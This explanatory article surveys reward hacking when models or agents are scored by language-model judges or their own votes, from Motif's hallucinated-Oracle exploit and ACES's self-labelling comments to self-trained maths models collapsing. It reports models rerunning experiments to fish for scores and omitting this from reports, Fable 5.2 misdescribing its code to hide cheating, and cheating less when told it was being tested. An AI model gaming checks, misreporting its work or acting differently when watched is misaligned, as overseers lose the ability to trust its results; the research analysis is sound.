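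Mitsides and colleagues fixed this by giving the student a bonus for reaching the goal, set to at least twice its average return in the full game. The bonus has to be large because reaching the goal ends the level, so the student can't collect more easy rewards. They also removed the reward for any achievement that the level gave the student at the start. A success rate measures ability only if the student is trying to succeed, so the teacher's score depended on first getting the student's reward right.

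With these changes, DiCode's students scored 17% higher in the full game than students trained by the best competing method, and won some late-game fights that students trained by earlier methods never won. To limit the shift between practice and the real task, DiCode spends 20% of training on the unmodified game. This is simpler than SAMPLR's correction and doesn't require known frequencies, but it leaves the other 80% uncorrected. If a program weakens a monster and the student can't see the difference, the student may still learn to expect an easier fight than it will face in the real game.

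## Language models that judge an agent's progress

In DiCode, a language model writes the levels, but the game determines whether the student has succeeded. Other systems also use a language model for scoring. The model reads a description of an event or looks at something an agent has made, and the system uses the model's judgment as the progress measure.

Language models are appealing judges because their training data contains a lot of information about the world. An agent that finds its first key has to learn by trial and error that keys open doors, and a curiosity bonus rewards the key only for being new. A language model can rate the key as useful immediately. The judge can be an ordinary pretrained model whose weights stay fixed, unlike a model that trains on its own ratings.

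### Rating messages in NetHack

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model's opinions to train an agent to play NetHack. About 10% to 20% of the game's screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." The method works as follows:

1. Agents trained to maximise the game score play many games, and the system saves what they see.
2. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, reads 500,000 pairs of messages and picks the one that suggests better play, or neither.
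3. A small network called a reward model learns to give each message a number r that reproduces these choices.
4. A new agent trains on a weighted sum of this number and the task reward. Llama 2 takes no further part.

The reward model turns its numbers into predicted choices with the formula

probability of choosing message 1 = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If Llama 2 picks "The door opens." over "It's solid stone." nine times in ten, the best-fitting numbers for the two messages differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. Only differences matter, so the researchers rescaled the numbers to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

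They then set the reward to zero for messages rated below the median, which removes some of the noise in Llama 2's answers. They also divided the reward by N³ the Nth time a message appears in a game. The second appearance is therefore worth an eighth of the first, and all the repeats together add at most about 20% to the first reward.

Without the penalty for repeats, the agent got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2's choices also encouraged it to seek out armour and weapons. This is standard advice for a NetHack player, but the choices didn't account for the fact that this agent had no actions for using them.

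With both adjustments, an agent trained on the bonus alone got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The comparison makes the judge look slightly better than it is, because the prompt told Llama 2 to prefer players who maximise the score by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. Without that hint, the agent still did well, but significantly less well than before.

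Training on the bonus could work better than training on the score because the score is a poor guide for a beginner. Each new dungeon level brings points, so the agent trained on the score hurried downstairs and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on the bonus killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. It also killed its own pet in about 33% of games, though this rate varied a lot between runs, compared with 99% for the agent trained on the score. Killing the pet earns points and removes a rival for later kills, but Llama 2 gave very low ratings to messages about harming the pet.

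Llama 2 also rewarded events that usually lead to something good, such as opening a door. The agent gets the reward before it finds out what is behind the door, which makes it easier to credit the right action. Unlike with a potential-based bonus, the agent keeps Motif's reward even if nothing good follows, so the reward can change which policy is best.

Some of the ratings were mistaken. Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 tended to choose longer messages. In one sample answer, it compared "It's solid stone." with a message about a staircase up and an orcish helmet. It chose the second, partly because a staircase suggested a way deeper into the dungeon. But a staircase up leads back towards the surface.

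The ratings also depend heavily on the prompt. When the researchers told Llama 2 to prefer players who fight, the agent killed 150% more monsters than with a neutral prompt. But the messages whose ratings rose most included "You miss the newt." and the game's question about whether the player really wants to attack the little dog. Llama 2 is given one line of text at a time, so a line about a failed attack can be rated highly because it is still about fighting.

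### The hallucinated oracle

The hardest test in the study was finding the Oracle, a character more than five levels down in one branch of the dungeon. The agent received a task reward of 50 for finding the Oracle and nothing otherwise. No earlier agent had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With Motif's bonus added to the task reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games.

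When the researchers looked at how the agent was doing this, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. Find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if it attacks first.
4. Stay alive while the monster's appearance keeps changing, until it looks like the Oracle.

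The program that ran the task checked whether a character near the agent looked like the Oracle. A hallucinated Oracle passed this check, so the program recorded a success.

In this case, the agent was pursuing the task reward and had found an easier way to get it. The bonus was too small to crowd that reward out. Klissarov and colleagues list a weight of 10 for the task reward and 0.1 for the bonus, so finding the Oracle was worth 500, while a message rated one standard deviation above average was worth 0.1 on its first appearance. Matching one success would have taken 5,000 such messages.

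The bonus probably helped the agent learn the skills it needed. The highest-rated messages include several about killing monsters and two prompts to eat a corpse. An agent that already fights, survives and eats what it kills will eventually eat a yellow mold. After the first accidental success, the task reward could reinforce the rest of the routine.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", which they define as misaligned behaviour that emerges from combining rewards that lead to aligned behaviour when an agent optimises each one separately. Their evidence is that an agent trained on the task reward alone did not learn the trick. However, that agent made no meaningful progress and couldn't survive long enough to reach the real Oracle. It may have avoided the hallucination route for the same reason, so the experiment doesn't show that the task reward would be safe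 for a more capable agent.

In a second, more informative comparison, the researchers reworded the prompt without intending to change its meaning. The new version called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement. With this prompt, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The unchanged success check still had the loophole, but the new bonus led the agent to a different solution.

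In a third experiment, the researchers kept the bonus but corrected the check, so that the agent passed only if it stood next to the Oracle without hallucinating. The agent still found the Oracle in some games, though less often than it had passed the original check. Part of the original claim therefore holds: the bonus did help with a task on which other methods had failed.

The experiments suggest that the success check was flawed and that the bonus determined whether the agent found the flaw. Fixing only the bonus would not have reliably solved the problem. Even with potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, the agent would have gained as much from hallucinating as before, because the task reward itself rewarded hallucination.

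The term is still useful as a warning about testing. Testing each reward separately would have produced one agent that played sensibly and another that achieved nothing, and neither would have revealed the problem. Trying both prompts on the ordinary score task wouldn't have revealed it either, because the agents' scores there did not differ significantly.

A better judge may not prevent this kind of failure. The agent completed the original Oracle task much more consistently with ratings from the largest version of Llama 2 than with ratings from two smaller ones. Klissarov and colleagues don't say how many of these successes were hallucinated, but if most were, the more knowledgeable judge made the agent better at exploiting the check.

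### When the product carries its own label

In Motif, Llama 2 finished its judging before the agent began to play, so the agent could choose which messages to trigger but could not write new ones. A language model judge is easier to mislead if the agent can add claims about its own progress to the text being judged.

This happened in ACES, a system by Pourcel and colleagues (2024) that uses language models to invent a varied collection of programming puzzles. A generator model writes a puzzle in Python, and a labelling model lists the skills needed to solve it, such as recursion or text processing. The system stores the puzzle in an archive under that combination of skills, and counts filling more of the archive as progress. It then prompts the generator for combinations that have few puzzles so far, using stored puzzles as examples.

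The generator began adding code comments that listed the skills each puzzle required. The labelling model based its labels on these comments, so the archive filled up with puzzles that did not need the skills listed for them. The remedy was to hide the comments from the labelling model. Dharna and colleagues cite the case as an example of language models manipulating a labelling system to look better than they are.

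This failure may require less planning than the word "manipulating" suggests. Programmers often explain their code in comments, and a generator asked for a puzzle about recursion may well write "uses recursion" at the top. If the comment leads to the right label, the puzzle enters the archive and can serve as an example for later ones. Such comments can then become more common without any change to the generator's weights.

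If there are ten possible skills, there are 1,023 combinations of one or more. A generator could fill the whole archive by writing 1,023 different comments above the same easy puzzle. By the system's own measure, the collection would be as varied as possible.

Hiding the comments blocks this route, but the code can still contain the same claims in other forms. A puzzle might include a variable called "recursion_depth" or a recursive function that the solution never uses. Running the code shows whether an answer solves a puzzle. The designers used a language model because there is no equally simple test of which skills a person or program would need to find that answer.

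Human judges can be misled in the same way. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clips that looked closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. In both the robot and puzzle cases, the judge saw a limited record of what had happened, and learning or selection favoured whatever looked right in it. Knowing more about how hands or puzzles work would not necessarily have helped, because the judge lacked information about the particular hand or puzzle.

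### Judging what is interesting

A language model can also select the tasks an agent practises. Learning progress alone is a weak guide because it includes progress on pointless tasks, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy in *OMNI* (open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness). People write a lot about what they find interesting or boring, and a language model trained on this writing can imitate their judgments. OMNI first estimates which tasks the agent is improving on. It then prompts the language model with what the agent can already do, and the model predicts which other tasks would be interesting. The agent mostly practises tasks that it is improving on and that the model judges interesting. In the experiments, agents trained this way learned more than agents that practised random tasks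 or chose tasks by learning progress alone.

The second filter can make a large difference. Suppose the agent is improving equally fast on 100 tasks. One is a useful new skill, and the other 99 are trivial variations on an old one. Weighting tasks by learning progress alone gives the useful task 1% of the practice. If the language model marks the variations as boring and the system cuts their weight to a thousandth, the useful task gets 1/(1 + 0.099), or about 91%.

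If the language model mistakenly marks the useful task as boring and one of the variations as interesting, the useful task gets only about 0.09% of the practice, less than a tenth of what it would get without a judge. The agent would then hardly ever attempt the task, so it would have little chance to show that the judge was wrong.

This kind of judge is harder to exploit than the one in ACES. It rates a task's description, which an agent that only plays the game can't rewrite. The agent can influence the judge only through its record of mastered tasks, which comes from success checks in the game. But the method depends on having those checks, which Klissarov and colleagues list as a general limitation of systems in which a language model picks tasks or subgoals. The hallucinated Oracle shows how a check can fail. The judge also becomes easier to exploit if the same system invents and describes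 the tasks, because that system could learn to make dull tasks sound interesting.

The judge's ratings are harder to check on unfamiliar tasks. Interestingness here means what people would find interesting, so researchers can compare the model's ratings with human opinions on tasks that people already understand. But an open-ended system is supposed to go beyond those tasks. When it proposes something unfamiliar, a low rating may mean that the idea is dull, or only that nobody has written about it.

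### Revising work to satisfy a judge

In iterative self-refinement, a language model writes a draft, a judge scores it and comments on it, and the writer revises it. This repeats for several rounds. Often the same model is both writer and judge, with different instructions for each role.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this on essays by comparing the judge's marks with human ratings. The judge's marks rose over the rounds, but the human ratings did not rise with them. How far the two diverged depended on the model's size and on how much of the conversation the writer and judge shared.

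The writer wasn't trained between rounds. Seeing the judge's marks and comments was enough to steer its revisions towards what the judge marked highly. Reward hacking usually develops over many thousands of training updates, but here it took only a few rounds of feedback.

Random error in the marks can explain part of such a gap. Suppose a writer produces ten drafts of equal quality, and the judge's marks vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest mark will be about 1.5 points above the mean. Marking that draft again would reveal the error, because the second mark would usually be lower.

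Consistent biases are harder to detect because marking the same work again repeats them. If a judge favors longer texts, as Llama 2 did with NetHack messages, a writer can raise its score in every round by adding a paragraph. The danger is greater when the same model writes and judges. If it is biased toward essays that open with a quotation, it will add quotations when writing and reward them when judging, so neither step will correct the bias.

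A judge from another developer might have different biases, which was the idea behind Ding's second model for checking relabeled failures. A stronger judge of the same kind may help less. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and could be more biased.

### Agents that misjudge their own work

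A language-model agent on a long task judges its own progress even if nobody asks it for a score, because it has to decide whether a step has worked, which draft to keep and when the job is done. If it wrongly decides that a step has succeeded, it builds on the mistake.

Suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step job right 80% of the time. It checks every step, never rejects correct work, and tries again whenever it notices a failure. The result depends on how many failures it notices:

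| Failures the agent notices | Accepted steps that are correct | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 11% |
| Half | 89% | 31% |
| 90% | 98% | 78% |

In all three cases, the agent reports that it has completed ten steps out of ten, so a reader cannot tell from the agent's own record which row of the table applies.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested how well recent models do its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The evaluators graded the results by the standards they apply to human employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. They did better on clearly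 defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment.

In one of the errors, GPT-6 Astra misjudged a pilot study it had to run on other language models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher who saw so many blank answers would probably have suspected the set-up first. The numbers in such a report can all be accurate, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the mistake.

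Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

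This last result is more informative than a count of how often models favour their own work, since a strong model's work may really be better. Here the human work was better by Epoch's standards, so the preference was a mistake. This mistake may also help explain why the models relied on first attempts, because an agent that overrates its draft has little reason to revise it. But the tasks and standards all came from one organisation.

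Epoch's work also shows that the problem depends on the task. The group removed a basic chart-making task from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. An agent that overrates its first attempts does little damage if those attempts are nearly always good.

### Reports that leave out the bad news

An agent can also recognise that its result is poor and still report a good one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a new technique for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a technique that people had published but the models had never seen.

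Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of the gain from the published technique, and 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Even this small gain seems to have come from existing methods.

Both models reported more than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol's report left them out.

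The reports also described the supposedly new methods in detail, though these methods contributed little, and the reports barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Most of the individual statements were true. Owen and Bye think the reruns are probably reward hacking, but say it is unclear how much they reflect deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

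Newer models did not match the published technique, although they had probably seen it in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. The model had searched the code it was given for the technique's name, but did not mention the technique in its report. A judge that read only the report could have credited the model with an invention.

In one reported case, an agent's account of its work misled a person, at least for a while. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Fable 5.2 on programming environments that offered an easy way to cheat. The automatic grader reported cheating in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. Fable 5.2's explanations made even the flagged attempts look like grader errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had claimed to use numbers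 slightly different from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

As with the ACES puzzles, the claims came with the code, and the reader believed them at first. Comparing the explanation with the code exposed the problem. Such a comparison is possible when the code is short and someone takes the time.

Such tests may also underestimate how often models cheat. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The post's author calls the findings very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work and this comparison covers a single environment.

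## Language models trained on their own problems and their own marks

When a language model overrates its own draft, the error usually affects only that draft. If developers train the model on its own marks, every misjudgment changes its weights, and the changed model gives the next marks. Developers train models this way because ordinary reinforcement learning for mathematics uses a program to compare the model's final answer with the correct one. Somebody has to know the correct answer, and fewer people do as the problems get harder.

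### How a model can mark its own answers

The most common score is a vote. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on test questions without their answers:

1. The model answers the same question many times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Each attempt earns 1 if its answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
4. The learning algorithm makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the updated model starts again.

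The method assumes that answers on which many attempts agree are more likely to be correct.

Another score is the model's confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty, a measure of how far these probabilities are from treating all tokens alike. If the vocabulary has V tokens and token j has probability pⱼ, the score for one position is

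self-certainty = Σ (1/V) log [(1/V) / pⱼ]

and the reward is the average over the whole answer. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the score is 0 for probabilities of 50% and 50%, 0.51 for 90% and 10%, and 1.61 for 99% and 1%. Related methods reward low entropy or the probability of the whole answer. None of these formulas refers to whether the answer is right.

The model can also judge its own work directly. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested a version called self-verification, in which the model writes a solution and then answers a separate prompt asking whether the solution is correct. A yes earns the reward. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

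### Six wrong votes out of ten

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. The correct answer is 15, but six attempts give 12, three give 15 and one gives 20. The six attempts that give 12 earn 1, and the other four earn 0, including the three correct ones.

Most of these systems then subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each wrong attempt in the majority gets +0.82 and each correct one gets −1.22. Training therefore makes the wrong answer, 12, more likely and the correct answer, 15, less likely.

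If each update doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, the next batches look like this on average:

| Batch | 12 (wrong, rewarded) | 15 (correct) | 20 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| 3 | 86% | 11% | 4% |
| 4 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 1% |

The average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.96 while the model's accuracy on this question falls from 30% to 3%. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes that answer more likely, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

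The same process raises accuracy when the majority answer is right. Suppose a model's majority answer is correct on 70 of 100 questions and wrong on the other 30. The model answers correctly 60% of the time on the first group and 30% of the time on the second, so its accuracy starts at 51%. If it ends up always giving its majority answer, accuracy rises to 70%, although no majority answer has changed. The model has become more consistent, but it no longer gives the correct answers it occasionally gave to the other 30 questions.

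*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. Either the model's most likely answer is wrong, or that answer is right but a small sample happened to favour another. Taking more samples fixes only the second problem. If the model gives the right answer 55% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the wrong answer wins outright in 26% of votes among ten attempts and in about 13% of votes among 100. If the percentages are reversed, taking more samples makes a wrong result more likely.

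### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on votes among 32 attempts per problem. They used three sets of training problems and tested the model on separate competition problems. With two of the sets, the model did about as well as one trained on the true answers. With all three, its peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's.

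The third set, DAPO, is harder and has more than 17,000 problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving slowly. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This policy is optimal under the voting reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority. It is also hard to escape, because when all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, none is better than average and the reward no longer changes the model.

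*Co-rewarding* (2025) gives an example of a model that worked through a problem correctly but then wrote 0 as its final answer, because its attempts agreed on 0.

Confidence rewards can fail sooner. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding self-certainty or low entropy. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually falling below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, such as those on answer format, and the models' reasoning improved only a little. Models that already followed instructions well gained little. Later in training, the models used words such as "but" and "wait" less often. These words often mark where a model reconsiders a step, and the model is typically uncertain there, so a reward for certainty discourages them.

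He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found early gains followed by decline with all of them. They adjusted the settings of each method separately, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

- Voting and self-certainty declined gradually.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of ten tokens has a probability of 35% and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.003%.
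- Rewarding low entropy made the model repeat itself, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and lowers the average.

The outcome also depends on the model. When He and colleagues used voting on Llama-3.1-8B, agreement between the voted rewards and the true rewards collapsed by step 40. For a Qwen model already trained on examples of reasoning, agreement stayed above 80% throughout. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that only one of its combinations of model and subject stayed stable, a mathematics model trained on mathematics with voting. The same model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was self-certainty.

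A small set of problems is safer than a large one. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained for 600 steps stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with few problems, the model soon settles on an answer to each one, and the reward then stops changing it. With a constant supply of new problems, the reward keeps pushing the model towards agreement, and giving every problem the same answer becomes the easiest way to reach it. This makes voting better suited to a short adjustment on a particular test than to long training.

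### Sharpening, and what spreads between problems

He et al. describe all these methods as sharpening, meaning that they strengthen what the model already prefers and add no new knowledge. To test this, they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

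*SeRL* (2025) similarly describes the purpose of voting as getting the accuracy of a majority vote from a single attempt. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately could never make the vote itself more accurate, but *TTRL* found that trained models could do better than their own initial majority votes.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of problems. Each training step adds up the changes computed from hundreds of problems and applies the total to one shared set of weights. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote therefore does little damage on its own, and the overall damage depends on whether many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction. If 100 errors each push the weights by one unit, they add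 up to about ten units when their directions are unrelated and 100 when they share a direction.

Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from voting were almost unrelated, while the changes produced by correct answers shared a direction. When they flipped 20% of the correct labels at random, the direction of the update stayed the same, but flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced its cosine with the correct direction to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. When the rule flipped 31% of the labels, the cosine was negative, so training would have made the model worse. Intuitor's reward scored 0.90, partly because it favours the same kind of answer on every problem.

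To measure the effect on accuracy, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with votes and once with true answers, and tested both models on problems not used in training. Among the 134 hardest, the original model's vote was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on votes, the trained model's vote was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would explain. Training on other problems had therefore helped the model solve these. The table shows the gain in accuracy on all 500 test problems, in percentage points.

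| Trained on | Gain with a single attempt | Gain with a vote among 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Its own votes | 23.7 | 2.6 |
| True answers | 26.2 | 9.9 |

Training on voted answers produced about 90% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy that training on true answers did, but only about a quarter of the gain in the accuracy of the voted answer. Sharpening therefore explains most but not quite all of the improvement.

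These runs lasted 20 steps, so they cover the early gains but not the collapse. A model that learns to answer 0 to everything makes the same error on every problem, and such errors do not cancel out. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than they would by chance. Most training experiments in this area use small Qwen models, which Wilson and colleagues point out can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the early gains may have little to do with the votes.

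### Models that also write the problems

A fixed set of problems eventually runs out or becomes too easy. Some systems therefore add a proposer, a model that writes new problems for a solver, like the teacher in an automatic curriculum.

In *Absolute Zero*, one model plays both roles, and the problems are about short Python programs. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use three kinds of task: predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. For the first two kinds, the proposer writes a program and an input. The system runs the program to get the output, rejects it if it fails or uses forbidden packages, and runs it again to check that the output is the same. The solver then makes several attempts, and Python checks them. If p is the share of correct attempts, then

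proposer's reward = 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1

The proposer's reward is highest for tasks that the solver rarely manages, but very hard tasks are risky because the proposer gets nothing if every attempt fails. A solver with a 1-in-8 chance of success on each of eight attempts fails all of them about 34% of the time. With eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is highest when the solver's true success rate is about 26%. *More* (2026) uses the same formula with eight attempts.

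Running a program twice also filters out most tasks that depend on chance, but a program that returns a coin toss result would pass half the time if no other check caught it.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder without any problems written by people, starting from a single program that returns its own input. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points overall.

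*R-Zero* applies the idea to written mathematics problems, where there is no program to run. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The most common answer serves as the answer key. If p is the share of attempts that agree with it, then

Challenger's reward = 1 − 2|p − ½| − repetition penalty, or 0 if this is negative

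The penalty for a problem is the share of similar problems in the batch. The Solver later trains on problems where between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

The formula resembles a learnability score, but p measures how often the Solver's answers agree, rather than how often they are correct. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) notes that the reward peaks when the answers are 50% consistent. Suppose the Challenger generates the problem "How many whole numbers are there between 1 and 10?" The answer is 8 without the end points and 10 with them. If the Solver counts perfectly but uses each reading half the time, the Challenger gets the highest possible reward. The table compares this problem with others, leaving out the repetition penalty.

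| Problem | Correct attempts | Agreement with the vote | Challenger's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and mastered | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Clear and half learned, with scattered errors | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Ambiguous, with both readings solved | No single answer | 50% | 1 |
| Hard, with a popular wrong answer | 20% | 50% | 1 |
| Confidently wrong | 10% | 90% | 0.2 |

The ambiguous problem looks half learned, like a level decided by a coin flip. Unlike the coin flip, though, training can make the Solver consistent by teaching it to prefer whichever reading won the vote. The reward for that problem then falls, but the Challenger can write another ambiguous one. Huang and colleagues say that their filter also removes ambiguous problems, because very low agreement often indicates ambiguity. The filter removes a problem with ten readings, but one with two readings passes easily.

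The last row shows the opposite weakness. A problem that the Solver gets confidently wrong would be valuable practice if it had a correct answer key, but the Challenger earns little reward for writing it and the filter discards it.

### How accurate the answer key stays

Huang and colleagues checked the answer keys over successive rounds, using GPT-4o as the judge in one test and Gemini in another. They also tried having one model play both roles. The scores below are averages on mathematics tests for a four-billion-parameter model, which scored 42.6 before training.

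| Round | Keys correct (GPT-4o) | Keys correct (Gemini) | Score | Keys correct, one model | Score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | Not tested | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

By the third round, between a third and a half of the answer keys were judged wrong, depending on the judge, partly because the problems got harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's problems correctly, but only 47% of those from the third. The judges may also have disagreed with the vote on problems that have no single right answer, so some of the keys counted as wrong may belong to ambiguous problems.

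The version with one model did worse throughout, and Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. *Absolute Zero* also uses one model, but it gets the reference answers by running the code, so the model's overconfidence can't make them wrong.

Wrong keys alone do not explain the decline. A smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters got worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its keys were correct, while the larger model was still improving when fewer than half of its keys were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated material also reduces variety and amplifies a model's biases. Wilson and colleagues' findings suggest that the similarity of the errors may be what matters, but nobody has yet measured this for *R-Zero*.

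*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for problems on which several solvers disagree. This makes the proposer less dependent on the quirks of one solver, but an ambiguous problem can make several solvers disagree as easily as it can make one solver give inconsistent answers.

### What the remedies rely on

The easiest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their true answers, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at almost the same point. This keeps the early gains but does not correct wrong votes made during training.

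They also took all the votes from the original model before training began. This fixed the answer keys, so the model could no longer increase its reward by changing which answer won the vote. Training was stable and about as effective as with fresh votes. But Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes produced far less of the useful update than fresh ones, even though they were nearly as accurate. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, and agreement among the original model's answers was enough to identify those problems.

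*Co-rewarding* compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a reworded version. This makes training more stable, since a mistake caused by the wording is less likely to appear in both. But if a model answered 0 to every question, its answers would still match perfectly.

True answers can be used for training as well as for deciding when to stop. When Huang and colleagues trained their models further on labelled problems after *R-Zero*, the smaller model scored 2.35 points higher than with labelled problems alone, and the larger model 3.69 points higher. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small amount of human guidance to a system based on *R-Zero*.

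Other systems take their answers from documents. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the solver uses a search tool, and the system compares the solver's answer with one fixed in advance. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. On its own, this formula gives the highest reward for a question with a wrong answer key, because a solver that answers correctly will always be marked wrong, so the system depends heavily on the quality of its keys. *Dr. Zero* (2026) also uses a search tool to ground its proposer and solver in outside information.

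Self-verification falls between marking one's own work and outside checking. He and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A correct combination is hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking and the rewards became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model ended up solving far more puzzles than one rewarded for low entropy. One of the models without instruction training succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts the researchers tried. He and colleagues class this as an external reward, but the model still does the checking, so the result may not carry over to tasks where checking is as hard as solving.

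Running code or using a proof checker marks answers independently of the model. He and colleagues argue that such checks stay equally reliable as the model improves, whereas a vote changes along with the model. The proof checker Lean can verify a proof in seconds even if it took a mathematician years to find.

| Source of the marks | Failure it removes | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Small labelled set, used for stopping | Late collapse | Wrong votes before the stop |
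| Votes fixed before training | Reward for changing the winning answer | The original model's mistakes |
| Documents | Answers based only on the model's opinion | Errors in the documents, unclear questions |
| Running code | Wrong answer keys for programs | Problems that no program can check |
| Proof checker | Invalid proofs | Formal statements that miss the intended question |

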